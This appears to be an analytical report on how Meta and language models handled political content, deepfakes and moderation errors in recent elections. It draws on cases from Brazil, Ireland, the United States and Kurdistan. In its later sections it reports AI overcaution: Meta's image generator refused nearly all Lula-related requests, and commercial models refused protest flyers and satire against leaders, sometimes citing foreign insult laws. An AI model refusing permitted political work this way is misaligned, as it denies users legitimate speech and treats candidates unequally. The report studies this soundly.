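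Even a perfect AI detector would not tell a moderator whether a post is deceptive. It would flag an honest translation of a speech that uses a synthetic voice and miss a dishonest edit made without AI. Meta (2025) describes a clip of Joe Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, in which someone had looped a moment of genuine footage to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's rule on manipulated media did not apply because nobody had used AI to alter the clip. A media detector also can't catch an invented quotation typed as text.

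A provenance record is data about a file's origin and edits that a camera or editing program attaches to the file and signs cryptographically. Anyone can then check whether the file or the record has changed since. The main industry standard is C2PA. If a valid record identifies an AI generator as the file's source, the platform can label the file without guessing. A valid record from a camera is good evidence that the camera captured the picture, though someone could have photographed a screen.

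A missing provenance record is very weak evidence of forgery, because most authentic files never had one and taking a screenshot usually removes it. A platform that treated unsigned video as suspicious would cast doubt on much authentic footage, including footage that politicians would like people to disbelieve.

In the Kurdistan case, Meta told the Board that it could automatically detect embedded data about AI generation only in still images. For audio and video, it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, which a forger is unlikely to do. The person who posted the councillor's video did not disclose the use of AI, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026) reports that Meta imposed no penalty.

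In its March 2026 decision, the Oversight Board called for stronger detection tools and better labelling. According to the Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Meta replied that it was exploring stronger provenance records, better detection and more robust watermarks, but was still assessing whether it could apply its high-risk labels more often and more consistently.

People who want a forgery to stay up will adapt it to the checks they know about, so tests on ordinary files may make a system look better than it is.

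### Forgeries that the rules allow

Meta left the councillor's video up because it found no violation of its rules on manipulated imagery, hate speech or misinformation. Its policy against "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private adults, and she was a public figure. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the company read the remark as a claim about some refugees, not all or most of them, and so not as hate speech. Meta removes misinformation only when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and no Trusted Partner had flagged the video as posing either risk.

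Meta also thought the video did not pose the "particularly high risk" of deception required for its high-risk labels, because it was not posted during an election or crisis, few people had engaged with it, and it seemed to be satire.

On 17 September 2026, the Oversight Board overturned the decision and ordered Meta to remove the video. A majority found that the video accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes and therefore broke the policy on hateful conduct.

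So the removal was based on hate speech, not the forgery. The majority said Meta's misinformation policy would not have justified removing the video, though it did call for a "High Risk AI" label.

Members of the Board disagreed about nearly every step, although they had months to consider one short video. One minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views, not refugees, and wanted a higher bar for removing political speech. On the misinformation question, some members preferred a milder "AI Info" label. Others thought the harm was serious enough to justify removal, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice.

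The Board described Meta's safeguards as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". It recommended wider use of the high-risk labels, tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and more data on when Meta applies AI labels. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* that the Board also wanted posts with a high-risk label to appear lower in people's feeds, and a warning screen before some AI-generated content. The order to remove the video was binding. According to Constantin (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, Meta had 60 days to respond to the recommendations but did not have to follow them.

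A second decision on the same day dealt with a different gap, since Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) says that the company's rule on manipulated imagery does not cover invented conduct. The case concerned an AI video that ridiculed a young Muslim woman in Europe who had campaigned for menstrual health education, showing her exercising absurdly and eating junk food. The Board found that the video broke the bullying policy anyway. It also asked Meta to extend the imagery rule to deepfakes of private people saying or doing things they never said or did, which would still not cover politicians.

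Meta also left up an eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, that showed the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar exaggeratedly frustrated about automated campaign calls. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) says the video did not break the misinformation policy. The video appeared during Hungary's 2026 election campaign, according to EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations. The network argues that Meta should label media whenever there is a reasonable risk that it will mislead a significant part of the public.

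These outcomes result partly from a deliberate change in policy. In *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková compared successive versions of Meta's policy and found that labelling gradually replaced explicit mentions of removing AI-generated misinformation. A language model that follows the current policy will leave up many fakes that might have been removed under earlier versions.

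### Ireland's presidential election

Three days before Ireland's presidential election on Friday 24 October 2025, a fake news bulletin imitating the public broadcaster RTÉ appeared on Facebook. It showed Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, apparently withdrawing from the race, and AI versions of RTÉ journalists reported the news. Connolly condemned the video as an attempt to mislead voters and said she was still a candidate. Irish news outlets reported that Meta removed it after about six hours. Connolly won the election with about 63% of the vote.

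This forgery should have been easy to judge because it broke Meta's rule about who is running, and anyone could check the claim with Connolly's campaign or on RTÉ's website. The main failure was the delay. A six-hour response would be tolerable in an ordinary month, but six hours is a long time in the last three days of a campaign. The video probably did not affect the outcome, because Connolly could still deny the story before polling day and won easily. The same delay on the morning of the vote could have done much more damage.

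The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026) reports on a wider study of the same election. Researchers flagged social media posts they considered harmful and recorded whether the platforms acted on them. They flagged 85 items as electoral disinformation. The platforms acted on 13 of these, or about 15%, and only Instagram and TikTok took any action.

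A researcher's flag does not prove that a post broke a platform's rules, so the 15% does not measure recall. If 26 of the 85 items broke the rules and the platforms acted on 13 of those, they acted on half of the violations. If all 85 did, they missed 72. The flagged items also may not be representative of election disinformation in general, and some platforms may have hosted harder cases than others.

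The count also does not show why the other 72 items stayed up. A platform might have ignored the flag, or reviewed the post and found that it broke none of the platform's rules. Publishing the reason for each decision would help to distinguish the two and would show whether the platforms need faster review, better evidence or different rules.

### The argument for leaving them up

Some people would see little wrong with leaving most forgeries up, since many reach hardly anyone and removing them may draw more attention to them than they would otherwise get. The councillor's video and the rest of its album received just over 5,000 views. Moderators' time is limited, so it seems sensible to spend it on posts that millions of people see.

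That argument is stronger for national campaigns than for local ones. Five thousand views are trivial in a general election, but they could represent a large share of a council ward's voters, if the viewers live there. Local politicians also have fewer reporters and staff to help them correct a lie. The Board's majority found Meta's argument about timing and reach "unconvincing", according to Bot Mutiny.

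A better argument is that a label tells voters what is wrong with a recording and still lets them hear it. In Kurdistan, the Board chose a label, which it considered the least intrusive way to inform voters, even though the clip was probably fake, the election was close and the allegation was serious. It has also allowed a manipulated video about the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte to stay on Facebook, according to Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025), although local fact-checkers had rated similar videos false.

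Labels work only if people see and understand them, which many people in Kurdistan could not have done. Meta labelled some copies of the recording but not the one in the Oversight Board's case. It worried about mislabelling posts that debunked or condemned the audio, a reasonable concern when a label is attached to a recording regardless of the caption. The Board found no evidence that labelling such posts would confuse people, and pointed out that labelling only some copies can make the others look trustworthy. Meta also did not offer the label in Sorani Kurdish, the language of the clip's subtitles, although Facebook is available in that language.

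Fake voting instructions and fake withdrawals are the clearest exceptions. A notice that a video "may have been digitally created" would have left Connolly's supporters wondering whether she was still on the ballot.

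## What went wrong in the Brazilian and US campaigns of 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, Brazil's president, the American protest movement No Kings and a candidate for the US Senate in Florida all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its own systems, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta was moving much of its moderation to language models that year, but the evidence so far doesn't support calling these disputes the first big failures of AI moderation. In Brazil and in the No Kings case, nothing made public shows that a language model misjudged a post.

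### Lula's complaint

In the first round of Brazil's election on 4 October, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won 45% of the vote and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, won 47%. The runoff was three weeks later. *Brazil, Meta fined 1.2 million* (Williams, 2026) reports that Lula's campaign said it was unable to pay for its content on Instagram for nearly 24 hours on 9 and 10 October. Meta attributed the outage to a global failure.

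On 10 October Lula's campaign took Meta to the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections and settles disputes about them. It accused the company of favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and restrictions in its AI tools. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta* (2026), the campaign alleged "unjustified reductions in reach" for its campaign material and ordinary posts. It also claimed that the visibility of Bolsonaro's accounts was artificially inflated, with engagement comparable to that of global celebrities.

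Meta's automatic translation turned the comment "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!" The Portuguese words for prisoner and president look alike, so an honest mistake is plausible. Most Brazilian voters would have read the original, which suggests that the error did more to damage trust in Meta than to change votes.

The campaign also objected to Meta's image generator. Panho (2026), in *TSE ordena que Meta trate de forma igual campanhas*, reports that the generator would not make montages about Lula.

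Meta denied favouring anyone, but by 14 October it had acknowledged faults in its view counts and in Lula's advertising account (IstoÉ Dinheiro, *Meta nega ao TSE favorecimento a Flávio Bolsonaro e reconhece falhas*, 2026). Folha de S. Paulo then reported on internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The report, which Wallace cites, also mentioned engineers who blamed technical faults.

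### An order to treat both candidates equally

On 15 October, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally and to make its AI tool apply the same criteria to both. Meta could not limit the reach of political posts, restrict searches or take posts down if doing so created an imbalance between the candidates. Each day of non-compliance would cost Meta 500,000 reais (about $98,000). A majority of the court backed the order the next day (Morales, 2026, *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta*).

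A platform can apply identical criteria to both sides and still produce an imbalance. If one candidate's supporters post ten forgeries and the other's post two, the platform will remove five times as many posts from the first group. That might count against the platform under a strict reading of the ban on imbalance, even though it made no mistakes.

On 19 October the court found Meta's first reply insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta's filing listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, describes 17 measures that Bellizze had ordered Meta to take to clarify what had happened, so the company's list may have answered the judge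 point by point.

A two-hour limit is sensible for advertising accounts late in a campaign, but the promise did not cover reduced reach for ordinary posts or restrictions on supporters and journalists.

Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and complained that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Brazil's electoral prosecutors sided partly with Lula, telling the court that Meta had not fully complied, in particular with the requirement to explain how its AI tool handled content about each candidate. They also argued that the errors differed by candidate and that this undermined Meta's technical explanation. On 14 October, federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into account takedowns, and a week later they filed a separate civil suit against Meta.

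Two days before the runoff, another judge of the electoral court, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, issued a further order at the request of Lula's coalition. *Entenda acusações de favorecimento a Flávio que a Meta deve explicar* (Patriolino, 2026) reports that he gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they distributed political content and to respond to a claim that they had removed journalistic posts. That claim comes closest to AI moderation because it concerns the removal of particular posts, but it is only an allegation. Any removals could have been the result of a language model, an older classifier, a human reviewer or a legal demand.

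Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes.

### What the fine was for

On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million. The fine covers three days at 500,000 reais a day, from 17 to 19 October, and six days at 1 million a day, from 20 October to the day of the runoff. Wallace puts Meta's revenue last year at $201 billion, so the company takes in the amount of the fine in about three and a half minutes.

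According to ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026), the court fined Meta for obeying some orders late or incompletely and others not at all. The justices found no evidence so far that the company had tried to influence the result, although some headlines gave the impression that they had punished it for helping Bolsonaro. Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, adds that Meta had replaced the court's deadlines with its own, filed reports in English and made statements too general to check. Bellizze refused to raise the fine to 10 million reais or to find the company in contempt, because proving deliberate interference would need a fuller procedure.

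Evidence in the case included documents, described by Macia, in which Meta disclosed that its image generator had refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Flávio Bolsonaro and 98.1% of requests relating to Lula.

Differences between the two groups of requests can hardly explain the gap. Those "relating to" Lula may include hostile ones that the tool would refuse for any politician, but if it had refused supportive requests equally often for both men, more than 97% of the Lula requests would have had to be of a kind that it always refuses. Bellizze accepted that Meta had taken steps to narrow the difference, but found no proof that it had achieved identical treatment.

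The court kept the technical documents about Meta's algorithms sealed as trade secrets, even from Lula's campaign, which may see the company's other evidence. Despite the fine, the court is still investigating whether Meta favoured a candidate, and Richter reports that there is no date for a final judgment.

### The No Kings suspension

On Saturday 17 October, No Kings held thousands of events across the United States, focused on early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, its Instagram account went offline. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that the group could not post again until after 5 p.m. This left it unable to use its main channel to supporters for more than three and a half hours. The coalition also said it had received reports of trouble reaching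 #NoKings and early-voting posts elsewhere on Meta's platforms.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised shortly after 6 p.m. He said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The group replied that, besides livestreaming, it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours.

Stone gave a different explanation the next day. He said Meta's network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags, with bursts on 17 October at about four times the earlier volume. In the rest of the statement, quoted in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026), Stone compared the rapid requests to automated bot traffic and said Meta's protections had taken the account offline incorrectly. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered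 No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that Instagram's engineers had traced the problem to "reading" activity.

According to Meta, the No Kings Instagram suspension happened because someone used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to read Instagram, and a security filter reacted to the speed of the requests. Meta says Claude had nothing to do with moderation, and the filter would presumably have reacted the same way whatever the account had posted. Business Standard's headline, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), could easily suggest that an AI had judged the protesters' speech.

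The filter may have correctly detected that software was making the requests. But Meta admitted that suspending the account was wrong, so the suspension was a false removal either way.

### The Florida Senate candidate

Wallace reports that Meta also admitted that automation had wrongly taken down the page of a US Senate candidate in Florida. The candidate had accused the company of election interference. Losing a page can cut a candidate off from donors and volunteers as well as voters.

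That admission doesn't show what kind of mistake it was. "Automation" could mean a language model that misread a post, an impersonation check that took the real candidate for a fake, or a security filter like the one that suspended No Kings. Each would need a different remedy, and a better policy prompt might prevent only the first. How serious the mistake was also depends on how long the page was down and how close the election was. Until those facts and the system responsible are known, the case is evidence that Meta's automation can silence a candidate, but not that language models do.

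### Which systems acted

Seen from outside, these restrictions look like one large failure by "the algorithm". Several different systems were probably involved.

| What happened | System responsible, as far as is known | Did a language model judge the speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta restricted Lula's advertising accounts | Fraud enforcement, according to the Oversight Board | Not shown |
| Lula's campaign could not pay for Instagram content | A global failure, according to Meta | Not shown |
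| Lula's posts reached fewer people, according to the campaign | Possibly ranking or sharing restrictions; disputed | Not shown |
| "Future prisoner" became "future president" | Automatic translation | No, it translated a comment |
| Meta's AI refused images of Lula | Image generator and its safeguards | No, it refused requests to make images |
| No Kings' account went offline | Network security filter, according to Meta | No, according to Meta |
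| The Florida candidate's page went down | Unspecified automation | Unknown |

A language model may well be part of the translation system, and perhaps of the image generator too, but neither system was deciding whether a post broke Meta's rules. A Lula supporter whose request the image generator refused could still make the picture with another company's tool and upload it to Facebook. The refusals were unequal service, which may matter a good deal in a campaign, but they were not false removals.

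The Brazilian court did not cause any of the restrictions in the table either, since its orders came afterwards and limited what Meta could remove. By contrast, Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, said in October 2025 that the Justice Department had asked Meta to take down a Facebook page called "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland", and Meta complied. A more accurate model would not have kept that page up, because Meta removed it at the government's request.

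### What the Oversight Board asked for

In a statement on 20 October about the disputes in Brazil and the United States, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) described "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's election work. They argued that the company's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. They also could not see why the group's accounts were not in cross-check, a programme that has people review decisions against certain important accounts before Meta acts. They attributed the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to excessive enforcement of fraud policies, and said the case should have gone to an internal team of experts.

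After Meta's failures in Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had called for a framework to measure how well the company's election work performed, with published results. The co-chairs also returned to that request. Meta often cites how many advertisements it has stored or accounts it has removed, but the co-chairs objected that these figures measure activity and do not show how effective its enforcement is or where the gaps are.

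They also wanted automated tools to take more account of language, nuance and political context. That is good advice for a model judging slogans or satire, but it would not have prevented the No Kings suspension if Meta's second explanation is right, because the filter was reacting to traffic. Similarly, a fraud filter may detect only that an account has suddenly started spending a lot of money, which is normal for a campaign three weeks before a runoff. For such filters, a list of political accounts that software may not suspend on its own would probably help more than interpreting their posts better.

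Slow review was also part of the problem. No Kings' account was visible again after about 90 minutes, so even the two-hour review Meta promised the Brazilian campaigns might have come too late to help on the day of the protest.

### Technical error or political favour?

Meta's critics think politics explains the restrictions better than technical error, and Legum makes the strongest case for this. No Kings opposes Donald Trump, Lula has criticized him, and Bolsonaro was his preferred candidate. In September, Instagram had suspended Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and Meta had called that a mistake too. The company had also given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and $5 million to his White House ballroom, and had paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook. Meta didn't answer Legum's question about whether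 the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings.

This establishes a motive, and the Chicago page shows that Meta sometimes does what the administration asks, but neither shows that anyone ordered these restrictions. Legum's list of mistakes that hurt Trump's critics is also weak evidence of bias, because Meta makes so many false removals that a determined supporter of almost any party could assemble a similar list. We would need to know how often Meta wrongly restricted comparable pro-Trump accounts to tell whether the pattern is real.

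Lula's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, argued in court that Meta had not explained why the error was "only for one side". How suspicious that pattern is depends on how many separate faults caused it. If six unrelated faults each had an even chance of hitting either campaign, the chance that all six would hit Lula is 1 in 64, but if the six symptoms came from two underlying faults, it is 1 in 4. A campaign's complaint also naturally lists the faults that hurt that campaign. Bolsonaro's own complaint suggests that the errors may not all have gone one way, though in a close race his campaign also had a reason to claim unfair treatment.

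The prosecutors pointed out that the errors differed by candidate. This is evidence against a single global failure, which should have hit both campaigns and many ordinary businesses at the same hours. It is much weaker evidence against Meta's fuller explanation, which combined unrelated glitches with strict anti-fraud measures and regulatory compliance. The internal messages that Folha reported fit that explanation fairly well. They confirm that Lula's accounts fared worse, but they also show engineers discussing technical faults, which one would not expect if those engineers had carried out an instruction to hurt him. However, the engineers might not have known of such an instruction.

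The timing of the No Kings suspension is weak evidence of whether it was deliberate, even though it looks suspicious. A company that wanted to silence the movement would suspend the account at the height of the protests, but a filter that detects bursts of activity would also be most likely to suspend it then, because that is when the organisers are busiest.

Meta's change of explanation is harder to excuse. Outsiders could check the first explanation by counting the account's posts, and the group's reply discredited it. The second is hard to check because only Meta and whoever ran the Claude tool would have records of the traffic. The same sequence would result from a cover story or from a hurried wrong guess that Meta corrected after engineers looked at the logs. Meta could do much to settle the matter by publishing how many accounts the same filter suspended that day for similar bursts,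 and how many of them had nothing to do with politics.

In Brazil, outsiders had even less reliable evidence about reach. Meta had admitted that its public view counts, the obvious measure of reach, were faulty. The company also objected that third-party analyses ignored differences between the campaigns' digital strategies and counted repeated views of the same video. Both objections are reasonable, but they leave outsiders dependent on data that only Meta holds, and the court has sealed the documents describing how Meta's algorithms work. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated moderation works or how they test it.

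The translation and image tools were easier to test from outside. Anyone could have entered "Lula futuro presidiário!!" to see whether the translator made the same mistake about the other candidate, or asked the image generator for the same picture of each man. If the generator protects sitting heads of state more strictly than their challengers, it should also have refused pictures of other presidents while allowing pictures of their opponents. That pattern would mean the gap came from a badly designed rule rather than a glitch or a favour to Bolsonaro, though the rule would still have disadvantaged Lula.

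On the present evidence, a security error is the more likely explanation for No Kings. In Brazil, Meta's own figures show unequal treatment by the image generator, and its staff reportedly acknowledged unequal restrictions on accounts, but nobody has shown intent. Political favour could also operate without an order to suspend anyone, because staff who know which government their employer wants to please might be slower to fix errors against its critics. The Brazilian court could still demand that Meta compare how long each side waited for comparable restrictions to be lifted, which would show any such delay.

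## Do the mistakes favour those in office?

Incumbent-favouring bias is a pattern of errors that helps people or parties in office against their challengers and critics. It would make every government a little harder to vote out. It is reasonable to worry that automated moderation has this bias, because officeholders have press offices, lawyers and some say over the laws that platforms must obey, and they are the people voters most need to be free to criticise. The Brazilian dispute is an awkward example of the problem, since Lula was a sitting president when Meta restricted his accounts.

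Bias towards those in office can easily be mistaken for partisan bias, which favours one party whether or not it governs. A platform with neither bias may still remove far more posts from one side because that side breaks the rules more often.

### When one side loses more posts

Suppose supporters of Ana Reyes, the fictional candidate for governor, write 10,000 posts, 400 of which break the rules. The sitting governor's supporters also write 10,000, of which 100 break the rules. A model that catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly removes 1% of the others in each group will remove 456 posts by Reyes's supporters and 189 by the governor's. Reyes can truthfully complain that her side loses more than twice as many posts, even though the model's error rates are the same for both.

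Finding a bias therefore requires comparing error rates. Telling whether the bias is partisan or favours incumbents also requires comparing places governed by different parties. In this invented example, party A governs the north of a country and party B governs the south.

| Pattern | False-removal rate in the north (A governs) | False-removal rate in the south (B governs) |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan bias towards A | 1% for A, 3% for B | 1% for A, 3% for B |
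| Incumbent-favouring bias | 1% for A, 3% for B | 3% for A, 1% for B |
| Equal treatment | 1% for both | 1% for both |

If both parties post equally often in each region, an audit that pooled the regions would miss the bias towards incumbents, because each party would lose 2% of its permitted posts overall. Most research on political bias in language models compares left with right, so it could easily miss this kind of bias.

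The best-known evidence on unequal rule-breaking comes from Twitter. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* of 9,000 people who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #VoteBidenHarris2020 and half #Trump2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 4.5% of the Biden group and 19.6% of the Trump group.

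The researchers examined the news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy 60 sites were. Because many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, the team also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. A neutral policy against misinformation could therefore have produced a large gap in suspensions.

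Mosleh acknowledges that the study doesn't show Twitter was neutral. Linking to a low-quality news site is not in itself a violation, and Twitter suspended accounts for many reasons. The study also provides little evidence about incumbency, because Donald Trump was president when his supporters shared those links but had left office by the time the researchers counted the suspensions.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar gap on X, where Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Left-wing contributors alone could not easily have produced that gap, since a note needs support from contributors who usually disagree.

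### Whose word the model takes

A model should check a claim about polling hours against the election authority's website. The same method fails when a post accuses the people who control the official source. If the nurse writes that the mayor closed a clinic, and the city's website says the clinic has "merged with another site", a model that treats official pages as the truth may mark the complaint as false.

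Some models repeat official positions as fact. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues quote an example in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In an answer about the persecution of Uyghur Muslims, Alibaba's Qwen 3 stated that the Chinese government "has always pursued a policy of religious freedom". A model that moderated posts on this basis would presumably class a post about detention camps as misinformation, although the researchers did not test that.

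In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked DeepSeek Reasoner how far it agreed with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence. Its agreement was 85% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person" and 0% when it attributed the same words to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the government's position. By that reasoning, a dissident's post would be suspect because its author disagrees with the government.

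China is an extreme case, so it doesn't show that an American or European model would defer to a state governor in the same way. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tests wrong answers with increasingly authoritative wording, from "one source suggests" to "according to the verified source". Researchers could test for deference to officials directly, and with few resources, by attributing a false denial to a blogger, a newspaper and a ministry in turn. They could then check whether the model becomes more likely to remove posts that contradict the denial.

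### Flags, orders and insult laws

Governments can also influence which posts a model reviews. Suppose a ministry's staff report 10,000 permitted posts that criticise the minister, and the model wrongly removes 2% of them. That is 200 posts the model might otherwise never have reviewed. A challenger with two volunteers can't report nearly as many posts by the minister's supporters, so the errors fall mostly on the minister's critics even if the model's error rate is the same for both sides.

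When an official reports a post under the platform's own rules instead of using a legal order, the removal may look like ordinary enforcement in the statistics. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish how many government requests cite Meta's rules and how many cite national law. Meta, Google and X publish some information about government requests. Since 2024, Meta has also told users when it removes their posts because of a government request.

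A government order could also cause a model to make mistakes later, because Meta's models learned partly from its reviewers' past decisions. If those decisions included removals made under official pressure, a model could learn to remove similar posts without another request. Meta could rule this out by excluding those removals from the training data, and should say whether it does.

Many governments have a legal basis for their demands. Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, according to UNESCO figures cited by the Oversight Board. Some countries also have specific laws against insulting a monarch (lèse-majesté) or showing disrespect to officials. A platform that decides it must comply can hide a post only in the country concerned, but a language model that has learned the law from its training data may apply it to users in every country.

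### What ten models refused to write

In July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reported a test of whether such laws affect what language models will write for people who live elsewhere. That March, the Board had sent requests in English to ten commercial models from six companies, using an internet address in Australia.

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising authority: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place it picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Two of its seven prompts asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical poem. The rest asked for opinions or for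 material that referred to violence.

The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. It used language-model classifiers to sort the responses into refusals and answers, and the classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise authorities in the restrictive places, compared with 14% in the permissive ones, but individual models differed greatly.

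| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The choice of model can matter even within one company, as Google's two models show. Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand on the grounds that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", though the request came from Australia. Others cited a general rule against attacking political leaders, which the same models did not apply when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board rightly warns that a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of why it refused.

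Insult laws may not be the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and none against Cambodia's king, although both countries enforce such laws. Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places tested. The models may have been avoiding subjects described as sensitive or dangerous in their training data. Ten hand-picked places are too few to separate this effect from that of the laws.

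The study is only indirect evidence about moderation because writing a protest flyer is a different task from deciding whether someone else may post one. A model may decline to write the flyer to avoid appearing to take sides, and still judge correctly that the flyer breaks no rule. A moderation prompt also includes the platform's rules, while the Board instructed the models only to be helpful and follow instructions.

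More importantly for elections, every target held power, so the Board's results can't show whether the models protect a Thai minister more than the minister's challenger. A model that refused to criticise any Thai politician would have produced the same figures. The study does show that some models treat political criticism differently depending on its target, which is a good reason to test them before using them to moderate it.

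### Place, language and the model's home country

Lipphardt and colleagues also studied model refusals, in a much larger test. They sent 1,118 sensitive statements and questions to 15 models, in 13 languages and from 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 replies. They counted outright refusals and evasive answers as "moderation", so their figures likewise concern the models' own replies rather than the removal of posts.

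Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded more than half of the statements about German politics when the request came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany, and about 29% when it came from Brazil. Comparing countries by their average across several models is less reliable. Russia had the highest overall rate, but its average excludes OpenAI's and Google's models, which were unavailable there.

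A voter's location would probably matter less in moderation, because a platform sends posts to the model from its own servers. In the researchers' test, adding a location to the prompt for Qwen 2.5 made no significant difference.

The effect of language is harder for a platform to control. Across all locations, the models refused or evaded 34% of the time in Zulu and 22% of the time in Portuguese. If moderation has a similar gap, it would hurt either the government or the opposition, depending on whose voters mostly speak the neglected language.

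The results on China come closest to showing that the mistakes favour those in office. DeepSeek's online service refused or evaded 47% of the material about China, compared with 20% for the other online models. Among models that anyone can download and run, the figures were 36% for the Chinese ones and 22% for the rest. These differences are consistent with models protecting their home government, but they don't establish whether the cause was Chinese law, the developers' caution or the training text. In the Oversight Board's study, DeepSeek's models also always advised against protesting Chinese authorities.

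*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) examines moderation more directly because it includes OpenAI's moderation service, which flags text that others have written. The service flagged material on topics sensitive in China more often than material in any other category. OpenAI has no obvious reason to protect Beijing, and a violence filter may react to any description of a massacre, whoever committed it. Such a filter would still make state violence harder to discuss. The researchers also saw undocumented changes in moderation over time, but lacked the evidence to connect them to political pressure.

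### The same words under another name

Experiments that change only the name attached to a text give cleaner evidence of unequal treatment. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They attached one of four party names, or none, and asked four models from OpenAI and Meta whether each was positive, neutral or negative about immigration.

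Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only those two parties' names had changed human coders' labels, but the models' labels also changed with the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties. In comparable estimates, naming the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by 46 points for the models and 22 for human coders.

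Considering which party made a statement is sometimes sensible. A promise of "a modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But using the party's name to resolve an ambiguity is a problem when the rule requires the moderator to judge by the words.

The experiment shows no sign of an advantage for governing parties. The Social Democrats and the People's Party governed Austria together for most of the years the manifestos cover, but the Social Democrats' name made the models' labels more positive and the People's Party's name made them slightly more negative. This difference fits the parties' positions on immigration better than their time in office.

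Germani and Spitale collected 192,000 ratings of how much four models agreed with statements. The models mostly gave similar ratings when no author was given. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered all four models' agreement with them. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

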